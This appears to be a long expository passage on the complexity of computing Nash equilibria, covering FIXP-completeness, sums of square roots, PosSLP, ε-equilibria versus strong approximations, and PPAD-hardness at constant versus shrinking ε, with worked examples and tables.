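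Some of these markets have only irrational equilibria, so a computer can't write them exactly as fractions. Shimizu (2026) proved in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that finding an equilibrium is also as hard as finding fixed points in general, which irrationality alone doesn't imply. The result holds even when each item has at most three bidders. The paper proves the same hardness for two models in which software scales all of an advertiser's bids up or down together.

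The main difficulty in the proof is to make an auction multiply. The second-highest of several bids is a piecewise-linear function of the bids, so the pricing rule alone cannot do it. But a bidder whose budget is binding takes part with probability equal to the budget divided by what always taking part would cost, which is a reciprocal. Shimizu showed that circuits with reciprocals of the form 1/(1 + τx), for a fixed fraction τ, and linear steps cut off at 0 and 1 are already FIXP-complete. Reciprocals can produce squares, because

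1/(1/x − 1/(1 + x)) = x + x²,

and squares give products, because xy is half of (x + y)² − x² − y².

*On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) also covers the companion class FIXPₐ, where the task, called strong approximation, is to find fractions within a given distance of an exact solution. The paper's auction problems are complete for this class too.

### Exponential degree

The polynomial that specifies a probability can have an enormous degree even when the game is small. The function with fixed point 1/√2 shows how this happens. Replacing 1/2 with d/169 gives a fixed point of √d/13. A circuit can run thirty copies of this function side by side, one for each prime d up to 113, and compute the average of their values as one more coordinate. At the circuit's only fixed point, that coordinate is

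(√2 + √3 + √5 + … + √113)/390.

Balaji and Datta (2023) recall in *USSR is in P/poly* that the sum of the square roots of k different primes has degree exactly 2ᵏ. Changing the sign of any of the square roots gives another root of the sum's minimal polynomial, and there are 2ᵏ ways to choose the signs. For k = 30, the degree is over a billion. By the FIXP-completeness theorem, a circuit that computes such a sum can be turned into a three-player game of polynomial size. Scaling and shifting the sum by fractions doesn't change its degree, so every equilibrium of the game has a probability of degree 2ᵏ.

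Writing out all the digits is not an alternative. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that even when a three-player game has only one equilibrium, finding a specified binary digit of one of its probabilities is #P-hard if the digit's position is given in binary. This makes the problem at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula.

### Comparing sums of square roots

The expression √2 + √3 + … + √113 is a short, exact description of a number. But a program that uses such expressions has to compare them, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently in general.

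The square-root-sum problem is to decide whether the sum of the square roots of given whole numbers is at most a given whole number. A more general version allows minus signs and so compares two sums of roots. Garey, Graham and Johnson posed the problem in 1976 while studying the travelling salesman problem for points in the plane. The length of a tour is a sum of square roots, so even checking whether one tour is shorter than another requires comparing two such sums.

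The obvious method is to compute both sides to more and more digits until they differ. The difficulty is that they may agree for a very long time. Consider these two lists:

- 0, 24, 30, 83, 86, 133, 157, 181, 197
- 1, 17, 41, 65, 112, 115, 168, 174, 198

Adding a million to every number, taking the square roots and summing each list gives two totals of about 9,000.445. The second is larger by only about 3.3 × 10⁻³⁷, a difference too small to show up in the usual fifteen or sixteen digits of computer arithmetic. The totals are so close because the lists have the same sum, the same sum of squares, and so on up to eighth powers. If each root is expanded in powers of the number added to a million, the terms up to the eighth power cancel when one total is subtracted from the other.

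Sums of square roots can also come very close to a whole number without reaching it. Steinerberger showed that, for fixed k and large N, a sum of k square roots of whole numbers up to N can miss a whole number by as little as a constant times N^(−ck^(1/3)), where c is a positive constant. Elder (2026) cites this result in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*.

According to Balaji and Datta, the best general guarantee requires a number of digits that grows exponentially with the number of roots. In practice, a number of digits roughly proportional to the input length is usually enough, and researchers have conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Polynomial-time algorithms can already detect exact ties, so these are not the source of the difficulty. For instance, a sum of square roots can equal a whole number only if every number under a root is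 a perfect square.

Balaji and Datta proved a partial result for the case where none of the k numbers is greater than k. For each k, a single string of polynomial length contains enough information to decide every such comparison quickly. Their proof shows that the string exists but gives no fast way to find it.

In November 2026, Elder still described comparing sums of roots in polynomial time as a longstanding open problem. OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming, published that month, does not solve it. The number of arithmetic steps in the algorithm depends only on the dimensions of the linear program, not on the size of the numbers. But a linear program that compares sums of roots would need the irrational roots as input. An extension of the algorithm allows certain quadratic constraints, but the standard encoding meets the extension's conditions only for a single root.

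### From square roots to equilibria

A game can encode a comparison of this kind. Suppose that k players use the probabilities √dᵢ/M at every equilibrium, where M is a whole number large enough to keep them all below 1. Another player has two actions, one whose payoff is the average of these probabilities and one whose payoff is always K/(kM). At equilibrium, this player must choose the first action with certainty if the sum of the roots is greater than K, and the second if it is smaller.

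Etessami and Yannakakis showed that three players are enough. For any ε > 0, their reduction produces a game with a single equilibrium, in which a certain action has probability 0 or at least 1 − ε, depending on the answer to the comparison. Even a rough estimate of this probability therefore solves the square-root-sum problem.

A two-player game is easy to solve once we know the supports, meaning the actions each player uses with positive probability, but this isn't true of three-player games. Even when a three-player game has only one equilibrium and every action is known to have positive probability in it, estimating one of those probabilities can be as hard as the square-root-sum problem.

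The same divide appears in games where only one player acts at a time. In a discounted stochastic game with perfect information, play moves between states, one player chooses the action in each state, and later payoffs count for less. In a stationary equilibrium, each player's choice depends only on the current state. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players, so every two-player game has at least one that consists of fractions. They also constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational, and used them to prove that the four-player problem is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem.

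### Machines that compute with real numbers

Comparing sums of roots is a special case of PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether the final result of a straight-line program is positive. A straight-line program starts from 0 and 1 and repeatedly adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. Its result is a whole number that can be very large. For example, computing 1 + 1 and then squaring 300 times gives a number with about 6 × 10⁸⁹ digits, which is too many to write out.

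*On the Complexity of Numerical Analysis* (Allender, Bürgisser and colleagues, 2005) builds on an algorithm by Tiwari to show that the square-root-sum problem reduces to PosSLP. Newton's method approximates √d by repeatedly replacing x with (x + d/x)/2, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits each time. A short program can therefore represent an approximation with exponentially many digits. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that PosSLP reduces to estimating a probability in a three-player equilibrium.

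Deciding whether the result of a straight-line program is zero is much easier. A computer can carry out every step modulo a randomly chosen prime, which keeps the numbers short, and a nonzero result will rarely leave remainder zero. But the remainder doesn't show whether the result is positive or negative. There is some evidence that PosSLP is hard. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (2024) cites Bürgisser and Jindal's result that, if a certain conjecture is true, a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would give one for every problem in NP.

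The difficulty would vanish on a machine that could do arithmetic on numbers of any length in one step. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a model of computation in which each memory cell holds an exact real number and each arithmetic operation or comparison takes one step. Tiwari's algorithm compares sums of roots in polynomial time on such a machine. Allender and colleagues proved that, in polynomial time, machines of this type with algebraic constants can solve exactly the same yes-or-no problems about finite strings as an ordinary computer that can solve PosSLP in one step.

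Even this machine can't output an exact equilibrium of every game. If it starts from whole numbers, it can only produce fractions by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, so it can't produce 1/√2. By contrast, programs in Crook and Pauly's model can produce better and better approximations to 1/√2, but they can't confirm that two real numbers are equal.

The one-step rule is also unrealistic. Etessami and Yannakakis point out that if such a machine could also round down to a whole number in one step, it could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and contains all of NP.

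### Yes-or-no questions about equilibria

For many properties, such as a given payoff for player 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with that property. If it does, an equilibrium whose probabilities are short fractions can serve as a proof. In games with three or more players, the only equilibria with the property may involve irrational probabilities, so the proof may no longer be short.

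These questions belong to ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2026) gives a recent example of an ∃ℝ-complete problem, which is deciding whether a game with three or more players has a quasi-strict equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player uses all of their best responses with positive probability. Games with three or more players may have none, but every two-player game has one, and finding it is a PPAD problem.

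In 2026, researchers and AI models sharply reduced the known upper bound on the difficulty of ∃ℝ. The new bound uses the counting hierarchy, a series of classes based on majority votes. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether at least one candidate solution passes a quick test, while in PP, the first level of the counting hierarchy, it means deciding whether more than half of the candidates pass. Roughly speaking, each higher level nests one more vote inside the others, and all the levels lie within PSPACE. In February 2026, *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* settled the corresponding question for equations with complex solutions. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* still listed the real case as open.

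Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, answered it with a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that ∃ℝ lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. OpenAI released a similar proof on 6 October that places ∃ℝ in the 26th level. Meiburg also showed that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve PosSLP and the square-root-sum problem if it can get the answer to any PP problem in a single step. This improves on the bound of Allender and colleagues, who had placed both problems three levels up in the hierarchy.

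The ∃ℝ result also limits how hard it is to find the digits of an exact equilibrium. An algorithm can check whether the game has an equilibrium in which player 1's first action has probability at most 1/2. If it does, the algorithm keeps the interval from 0 to 1/2, and otherwise it keeps the interval from 1/2 to 1. It halves the interval in this way as often as needed, then does the same for the next probability, considering only equilibria that fit the intervals already found. When it finishes, some exact equilibrium has every probability in its final interval.

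Each step is an ∃ℝ question, and polynomially many steps give polynomially many digits. In 2010, Etessami and Yannakakis knew no better general bound for this task than PSPACE. The task is now known to be in the counting hierarchy, but this does not imply a fast algorithm, because the hierarchy contains all of NP.

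## What does an ε-equilibrium guarantee, and what does it give up?

An ε-equilibrium guarantees that no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Every game has one whose probabilities are short fractions, and anyone can check it quickly. But an ε-equilibrium's probabilities may be far from those of any exact equilibrium, and some players may still gain slightly by changing strategy.

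### Rounding an exact equilibrium

In a game with m players, n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, we can round the probabilities of an exact equilibrium to multiples of 1/k, for any positive whole number k. We first round every probability down. Each player's total then falls short of 1 by a few units of 1/k, which we add back, one unit each, to actions whose probabilities went down. Each player's probabilities add up to 1 again, each has changed by less than 1/k, and actions with probability zero still have probability zero.

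The rounding shifts less than n/2k of each player's probability from some actions to others. As payoffs lie between 0 and 1, shifting an amount τ of one player's probability changes any expected payoff by at most τ. What a player earns from a particular action depends only on the m − 1 opponents, so it changes by at most (m − 1)n/2k. Before the rounding, all the actions a player used were tied for best. Afterwards, the best action may have gained that much and a used action may have lost that much, so no player can gain more than

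(m − 1)n/k.

Therefore, if k is at least (m − 1)n/ε, some profile of multiples of 1/k is an ε-equilibrium. With three players, 100 actions each and ε = 0.01, k = 20,000 is enough, so each probability in that profile is a whole number of at most five digits divided by 20,000. An exact equilibrium of a three-player game can involve a polynomial of degree over a billion. Daskalakis and colleagues use multiples of ε/(2mU), where U is the largest sum of all the payoffs in one player's table. This grid is usually finer than necessary, but its fractions are still short.

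Gambit's three-player game, whose only equilibrium involves √601, shows how small the error can be. Rounding to two decimals gives probabilities of 0.62 for Top, 0.48 for Left and 0.38 for strategy 1. The expected payoffs are then:

| Player | First action | Second action | Current mixture | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8448 (Top) | 0.8424 (Bottom) | 0.843888 | 0.000912 |
| 2 | 0.8512 (Left) | 0.8556 (Right) | 0.853488 | 0.002112 |
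| 3 | 0.5952 (strategy 1) | 0.5928 (strategy 2) | 0.593712 | 0.001488 |

Player 2 can gain the most, about 0.0021, by always playing Right. Each player's payoffs run from 0 to 3, so this is about 0.0007 when payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The general bound for k = 100 is 0.04, which is much larger because it covers the worst case.

Rounding proves that a short ε-equilibrium exists, but it doesn't give a way to find one, because it starts from an exact equilibrium. Trying every profile on the grid is infeasible in large games. With 100 actions and k = 20,000, each player has about 10²⁷⁰ strategies.

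### Checking a proposed answer

Checking a proposed ε-equilibrium is as easy with many players as with two. It takes one pass through the payoff table, multiplying each entry by the probabilities of all the opponents' actions. The table above is a complete check of the rounded profile and does not use √601. The checker does not need to know an exact equilibrium or trust whoever proposed the profile.

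An ε-equilibrium has a short description and is easy to check, so finding one is an ordinary search problem. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete, but finding an ε-equilibrium is in PPAD. Shimizu describes the same split for the advertising auctions with random participation, whose approximate version is PPAD-complete. The exact and approximate versions differ because a reduction that tolerates small errors can replace a curve such as x² with short straight segments, while an exact reduction has to reproduce the curve.

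### Excluding bad actions

An ε-equilibrium limits only a player's average loss, so a player can still use a very bad action if they do so rarely. If one action always gives a payoff of 1 and another always gives 0, playing the second with probability 0.01 lowers the average payoff by only 0.01. A well-supported ε-equilibrium requires every action a player uses to have an expected payoff within ε of the best response's. In this example, the second action's payoff is 1 below the best, so the player could not use it unless ε were at least 1.

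Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary one, because an average of payoffs within ε of the best is itself within ε of the best. In the other direction, we can turn an ordinary ε-equilibrium into a well-supported one with more slack. Call an action bad if it earns less than the player's best response by more than some number t. The average shortfall is at most ε, so a player's bad actions have total probability less than ε/t. Now let every player move this probability to a best response. The payoff of any action changes by at most (m − 1)ε/t, so every action still in use is within t + 2(m − 1)ε/t of the best. The best choice of t makes the two terms equal, and the slack becomes

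√(8(m − 1)ε).

An ordinary slack of 0.0000125 is therefore enough to get a well-supported slack of 0.01 in a two-player game. For payoffs up to 1, Daskalakis and colleagues give a somewhat larger bound, √ε(√ε + 1 + 4(m − 1)), which also shrinks like √ε.

For a fixed number of players, the conversion takes a constant slack to a constant slack and an inverse-polynomial slack to an inverse-polynomial slack, though the values may change. If the number of players grows with the game, this can fail because of the factor m − 1. In a graphical game, the number of neighbours replaces m − 1, because the only other players who affect a player's payoff are its neighbours.

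A rounded equilibrium needs no conversion, because rounding never gives positive probability to an action that had none. In the rounded equilibrium of the √601 game, the largest difference in expected payoff between a player's actions is 0.0044, for player 2. After scaling, the profile is well-supported with a slack of about 0.0015, roughly twice its slack as an ordinary ε-equilibrium.

### Almost an equilibrium, but not near one

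A strong approximation is a profile whose probabilities all lie within some distance δ of those of a single exact equilibrium. If δ is at most ε/(mn), a strong approximation is also an ε-equilibrium, by much the same argument as for rounding. But an ε-equilibrium may not be near any exact one. In the following game, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
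| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0.99, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 always prefers Left, and player 1 then prefers Top, so the only equilibrium is (Top, Left). But (Bottom, Left) is a well-supported 0.01-equilibrium, because player 1 can gain only 0.01 by switching. Player 1 plays Top with probability 0 there and probability 1 in the exact equilibrium, which is the largest possible difference. Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system that is far from its resting point even though the net force on it is tiny.

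Reducing ε solves the problem in this game. With ε = 0.0001, player 1 can play Bottom with a probability of at most about 1%. Likewise, in any single game and for any distance δ > 0, there is an ε > 0 small enough that every ε-equilibrium lies within δ of an exact one. Otherwise, there would be ε-equilibria for ever smaller ε that all stayed at least δ away from every exact equilibrium. A subsequence of them would converge, and no player could gain by deviating from the limit. The limit would then be an exact equilibrium at least δ away from every exact equilibrium, including itself, which is impossible.

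This argument does not determine how small ε must be. Etessami and Yannakakis use this gap to explain why earlier writers seemed to disagree. Robert Anderson had proved several theorems of the form "almost implies near", while Herbert Scarf, who devised the first general algorithm for approximate fixed points, had remarked that there is no constructive way to get from almost to near. Anderson's theorems treat one function at a time, whereas Scarf was discussing methods that must work for every function and can only evaluate it at chosen points. No finite number of evaluations is enough for such a method to get near a fixed point. An algorithm for games falls between these cases because it can read the payoffs but must work for every game. It therefore matters how fast the necessary ε shrinks as games grow.

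With two players, an ε with polynomially many digits is small enough. The proof takes an ε-equilibrium and uses a linear program to look for an exact equilibrium close to it. The program minimises a number z, subject to two requirements:

- Every action that had probability at most √ε must now have probability at most z.
- Every other action must earn within z of the best response.

The original profile meets both requirements with z = √ε, since an action whose probability and shortfall were both above √ε would make the average loss greater than ε. The smallest possible z is a fraction whose length depends on the length of the program. If ε is small enough, every positive fraction of that length is larger than √ε, so the minimum must be zero. At z = 0, the rare actions have probability zero and all the others are best responses, so the profile is an exact equilibrium.

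With more players, the expected payoffs contain products of probabilities, and a small game can produce extremely small numbers by repeated squaring. Starting from 1/2, j squarings give t = 1/2^(2ʲ). Etessami and Yannakakis build a three-player game with a single equilibrium, in which player 1 uses two particular actions with probabilities proportional to t and 2t. They then add a fourth player, who has two actions and earns 1 for matching player 1's choice between those two. The other players' payoffs do not depend on player 4.

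At the only equilibrium, player 4 must always choose the second action, because it is twice as likely to match. But switching to always choosing the first lowers player 4's expected payoff by less than t, so the resulting profile is a t-equilibrium even though one probability is wrong by 1. The size of the game grows only polynomially with j, but for j = 20, t begins with more than 315,000 zeros after the decimal point. An ε small enough to exclude the wrong profile would therefore have exponentially many digits. In three-player games, the error can be exponentially close to 1.

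Finding a point near an equilibrium is thus a separate problem from finding an ε-equilibrium, and apparently a much harder one, because solving it would also solve the square-root-sum problem. Etessami and Yannakakis warn that confusing the two can lead to unjustified conclusions. For instance, because ε-equilibria are easy to check, someone who confused the two problems could conclude that the square-root-sum problem is in NP, which nobody has proved.

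The class FIXPₐ consists of the strong-approximation versions of FIXP problems, with the distance δ given in binary. Finding a strong approximation to an equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete for three or more players.

### Reasons to accept a small gain

Short answers and easy checks make ε-equilibria convenient for computation, but there are also economic reasons to study them. One reason is that nobody knows the payoffs of a real game exactly. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, consider an analyst who does not want to miss any equilibrium of the real game. If every payoff in the analyst's model is within ε/2 of the true one, every equilibrium of the real game is an ε-equilibrium of the model. The model may understate the current payoff by up to ε/2 and overstate the alternative by up to ε/2, so a deviation that gains nothing in the real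 game gains at most ε in the model.

When nobody randomises, every ε-equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of a game whose payoffs differ from the original's by at most ε/2. Raising each player's payoff at the profile by ε/2 and lowering the payoff from every deviation by ε/2 gives such a game. With mixed strategies, this can fail. Mailath and colleagues give an example in which player 1 always earns 1 more from Bottom than from Top. Playing Top with probability ε is consistent with an ε-equilibrium, but for small ε no slight change to the payoffs could make Top worth playing.

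Well-supported ε-equilibria avoid this difficulty. If a player's best response earns v, every action the player uses earns between v − ε and v. Shifting each used action's payoffs by a constant of at most ε/2 can therefore make them all earn v − ε/2, and lowering every unused action's payoffs by ε/2 leaves none of them earning more than that. With these changes made for every player, the profile is an exact equilibrium. The well-supported ε-equilibria of a game are exactly the equilibria of the games whose payoffs differ from its own by at most ε/2. If the slack is meant to allow for uncertainty about payoffs, the well-supported version is the right one to use.

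Changing strategy can also be expensive. A firm may have to retrain its staff or renegotiate contracts, and even working out the best response takes time. If every change costs at least ε, nobody profits by leaving an ε-equilibrium. But switching costs can also keep players from reaching an ε-equilibrium, so they explain only why players would stay at one.

In a game, the slack measures a player's incentive to change strategy. In other fixed-point problems, a small error may have no such useful interpretation. Suppose a player wins a game with probability t > 0 in each round and otherwise plays another round. The overall chance of winning, v, satisfies v = t + (1 − t)v, so v = 1. But the guess v = 0 violates the equation only by t, which may be tiny. Etessami and Yannakakis point out that it is easy to find values that nearly satisfy the equations for simple stochastic games, which combine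 moves by two players with moves by chance. Such values may give no information about who is likely to win.

### Incentives and the scale of payoffs

One objection to ε-equilibria is that even a small gain gives a player a reason to move. That move may also give another player a larger gain from moving. For example, the game with Top and Bottom can be changed so that player 2 earns 1 for playing Left against Bottom or Right against Top, and 0 otherwise. Bottom and Left is still a 0.01-equilibrium. But if player 1 switches to Top for the extra 0.01, player 2 gains 1 by switching to Right, and player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

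Exact equilibria have a similar weakness, since they also rule out gains only when one player deviates alone. In a mixed equilibrium, players are indifferent between the actions they mix, so they have no reason to keep to their probabilities. An approximate equilibrium replaces this indifference with a small incentive to change. How much that matters depends on what ε is worth to the players. One percent of the payoff range may be trivial for two friends choosing a restaurant but worth a great deal to an airline.

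Dividing by the range of payoffs makes ε comparable between games, but it also lets one irrelevant outcome change what ε means. Suppose Alice and Bob each get a third option that always gives them a payoff of −198. The payoffs then run from −198 to 2, so an ε of 0.01 equals 2 in the original units. Neither can gain more than 2 by changing restaurants, so every combination of restaurants is now a 0.01-equilibrium, even the one where each goes alone to the restaurant they like less.

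Here we can delete the third option before scaling, because it is worse than the others whatever the other player does, so no exact equilibrium uses it. Deletion does not help if a disaster depends on several players' choices, since each choice may be reasonable on its own. The analyst can then state the permitted gain in meaningful units, such as money, and report the payoff range alongside it. Relative approximation measures the gain as a share of the payoff, so it is unaffected by multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant, but adding a constant to them changes it.

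### Cooperation in long games

ε-equilibria can also include behaviour that exact equilibria rule out. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In each round, both players earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a player who defects alone earns 14 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting is always better in the last round. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first round. In every exact equilibrium, the players defect throughout.

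Roy Radner studied players who care about their average payoff over T rounds and accept a small loss. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until the second-to-last round as long as the opponent does too. If the opponent starts defecting after round j, the player's best response would have been to defect one round before the opponent. Compared with that response, the player earns 10 instead of 14 in round j, 0 instead of 4 in the next round, and the same in all other rounds. The total loss is 8, or 8/T per round, and it is never larger, whichever round the opponent chooses. Defecting much too early loses more, because each round of lost cooperation lowers the total payoff by 6.

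Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, give the general condition under which cooperating until near the end is within ε of the best response: ε > (b + c − 10)/T, where b is a lone defector's payoff, c is each player's payoff when both defect, and T is the number of rounds. With the payoffs above and 60 rounds, the threshold is 0.13 points, or just under 1% of the range from 0 to 14. With two rounds, it is 4 points, or 29%.

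Radner had already applied the idea to industries in a 1980 paper, which appears in a later collection as *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Daughety, 2009). In the paper's model, firms choose how much to produce, and their total output sets the price. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

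One can see this as a defect, since the slack allows outcomes that fully rational players would never reach. Mailath and colleagues show that the result depends on when players measure their gains. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 5%, and defecting in the last round gains 1 point. At the start of a 101-round game, that gain is worth only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so cooperating throughout is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01. But when the last round arrives, the gain is worth the full point. If players must be within ε of the best response in every round, with gains valued as of that round, then they defect from the start for any ε below 1.

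Mailath and colleagues also note that cooperation disappears if the length of the game stays fixed and ε becomes small enough. Radner's result holds for ever smaller ε only because the game gets longer as ε shrinks. Choosing carefully both ε and when players evaluate their gains therefore resolves much of the objection.

Another reply is that people do cooperate in long finite games. Friedman and Oprea paired students anonymously to play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, varying how often they could change their choice but not the payoffs. After some practice, mutual cooperation was practically zero when players chose only once and about 30% when they could choose again in each of eight equal stages. When they could switch at any time, it approached 80% on average. In further sessions with two to 60 stages, cooperation rose almost linearly as the stages became shorter, and at 60 stages it was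 close to the continuous-time level. Exact equilibrium theory predicts constant defection for any number of stages.

These results support Radner's reasoning more than they support ε-equilibrium as a method of prediction. Defecting in every round is an exact equilibrium and therefore also an ε-equilibrium, so the concept allows both cooperation and defection without predicting which will occur. The prediction of cooperation comes from Radner's additional observation that waiting to defect is nearly optimal against anything the opponent is likely to do.

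### When an approximate answer is not enough

An ε-equilibrium limits how much any player can gain by changing strategy. It may not help at all in predicting how often a player will choose Top, as the game with Top and Bottom shows. That requires an exact equilibrium or a strong approximation. So does calculating a market price or a player's chance of winning, unless the analyst can show separately that a small error in the equations means a small error in the answer.

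Nearness also matters when the analyst wants a particular kind of equilibrium. Some exact equilibria rely on choices that would be foolish if another player made a mistake. Economists exclude these with stricter definitions, such as Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, in which players may make mistakes but are much less likely to make worse ones. Formally, it is a limit of profiles that give every action a positive probability. Whenever one action earns less than another, its probability must be at most η times the other's, and η shrinks to zero in the limit. An ε-equilibrium need not meet this condition, because a small average loss puts little constraint on the relative probabilities of different mistakes.

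Finding a proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players, and finding a strong approximation to one is FIXPₐ-complete for three or more. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* extends both results to games written as sequences of moves, where the number of complete strategies can be exponential in the length of the description. Unlike checking an ε-equilibrium, which is easy, verifying that a given profile is a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players.

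## Why is hardness at a constant ε the stronger result?

Hardness at a constant ε is stronger than hardness at a shrinking ε because a larger ε makes the task easier. If an equilibrium is hard to find even when every player may forgo up to 1% of the payoff range, it is also hard to find when they may forgo less. The converse does not hold, because in some classes of games exact equilibria are hard to find but good approximations are easy.

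### How hardness carries down

If δ is smaller than ε, every δ-equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, because a player who can gain at most δ can gain at most ε. An algorithm that finds δ-equilibria therefore finds ε-equilibria, so if no fast algorithm finds ε-equilibria, none finds δ-equilibria. PPAD-hardness at ε likewise implies PPAD-hardness at δ, because a reduction that converts any ε-equilibrium into a solution of End-of-Line also converts any δ-equilibrium into one.

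The argument also works when the slack depends on the size of the game. If each player has n actions and n is at least 100, then 1/n is at most 0.01, so an algorithm for slack 1/n also solves the game with slack 0.01. There are only finitely many smaller sizes, and an algorithm can solve those games by trying every profile on a fixed grid. Hardness at 0.01 therefore implies hardness at 1/n, at 2⁻ⁿ and at zero.

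### What each level rules out

Hardness results for different values of ε rule out different kinds of algorithm. The table shows how three possible running times grow with the number of actions n.

| Running time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1/n | ε = 2⁻ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² log₂(1/ε) | about 3.3n² | n² log₂ n | n³ |
| n²/ε | 10n² | n³ | n² × 2ⁿ |
| n^(1/ε) | n¹⁰ | nⁿ | n^(2ⁿ) |

An algorithm with running time n² log₂(1/ε) needs the same number of steps for each extra digit of accuracy, and its running time stays polynomial in n even at ε = 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm with running time n²/ε is an FPTAS, which means its running time is polynomial in both the game size and 1/ε. That running time is still polynomial in n at ε = 1/n, but not at ε = 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm with running time n^(1/ε) is a PTAS, which only has to run in polynomial time for each fixed ε.

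Hardness at 2⁻ⁿ therefore excludes only the fastest of the three. Hardness at 1/n also excludes every FPTAS, and hardness at some constant excludes every PTAS as well. These exclusions assume that PPAD contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. Constant hardness excludes even a PTAS too slow to use in practice, such as one that takes n^(1/ε) steps, which is 10²⁰⁰ steps for 100 actions and ε = 0.01.

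### From exponentially small to constant slack

The first PPAD-completeness proof for games, by Daskalakis and colleagues, covered four players and an exponentially small ε. Their proof embeds the paths of End-of-Line in a three-dimensional cube, divided into 2³ⁿ small cubes with sides of length 2⁻ⁿ. There must be exponentially many small cubes, or an algorithm could check them all, and that many fit in three dimensions only if they are extremely small. The players' probabilities represent the coordinates of a point in the cube, so they have to be accurate to about n binary digits.

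In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) replaced the fine grid with a coarse one in many dimensions. A three-dimensional grid with 2³⁰⁰ points needs 2¹⁰⁰ points along each side, or about 10³⁰. A 100-dimensional grid with the same number of points needs only eight along each side, so three binary digits are enough for each coordinate.

The drawback is that the game must encode many more numbers, and in a two-player game they all have to fit into two mixed strategies. If the calculation involves K numbers, each gets only about 1/K of a player's total probability, and the errors must be smaller still. Chen and colleagues require each step to be accurate to within 1/K³. Their game has 2K actions per player and payoffs as large as (2K)³, so scaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 divides the slack by another factor of order K³. This leaves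 a slack of order 1/K⁶ for well-supported equilibria. Converting to an ordinary ε-equilibrium squares this, which gives a slack of n⁻¹² for a game with n actions.

With 100 actions, n⁻¹² is 10⁻²⁴. Nobody knows the payoffs of a real game that precisely, so one could object that hardness at ε = n⁻¹² concerns only accuracy nobody needs.

In a many-player game, each player has a full unit of probability, so the numbers encoded as probabilities do not have to be fitted into a single unit. In *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, Rubinstein (2014) proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant ε, even for polymatrix games in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. For two players, a quasi-polynomial algorithm makes PPAD-completeness at a constant ε unlikely. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein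 (2016) instead ruled out a PTAS under PPAD-ETH, the assumption that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time in the size of its circuits.

| Slack | What the algorithm must find | What hardness rules out | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | An exact equilibrium | A polynomial-time exact method | Chen and Deng, 2006, for two players; Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010, for three or more (FIXP-complete) |
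| Exponentially small, such as 2⁻ⁿ | A profile whose accuracy grows by a digit with each added action | Time polynomial in n and the number of digits of accuracy | Daskalakis and colleagues, 2005, for four players; others soon after for three and two |
| Inverse-polynomial, such as 1/n | A profile whose slack shrinks slowly as the game grows | An FPTAS | Chen and colleagues, 2006, for two players |
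| Constant, such as 0.01 | A profile with the same slack at every size | A PTAS | Rubinstein, 2014, for many players; Rubinstein, 2016, for two players under PPAD-ETH |

For two players, the top two rows are essentially the same problem, because linear programming can recover an exact equilibrium from an approximation that is accurate enough.

Hardness at a constant ε implies hardness at smaller ε only within the same class of games, so the many-player result at a constant ε does not imply one for two players. Becker and colleagues blur this distinction when they list Rubinstein's many-player theorem in a history of PPAD-hardness "even for two players". The two-player theorem of 2016 rules out more algorithms than the inverse-polynomial result, but it needs a stronger assumption.

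### Hardness that survives noise

Hardness at a larger ε also shows that games can remain hard when their payoffs change slightly. The simplex algorithm for linear programming takes exponential time on some inputs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that slight random changes to the input make its expected running time polynomial. Researchers hoped the same would be true of the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games.

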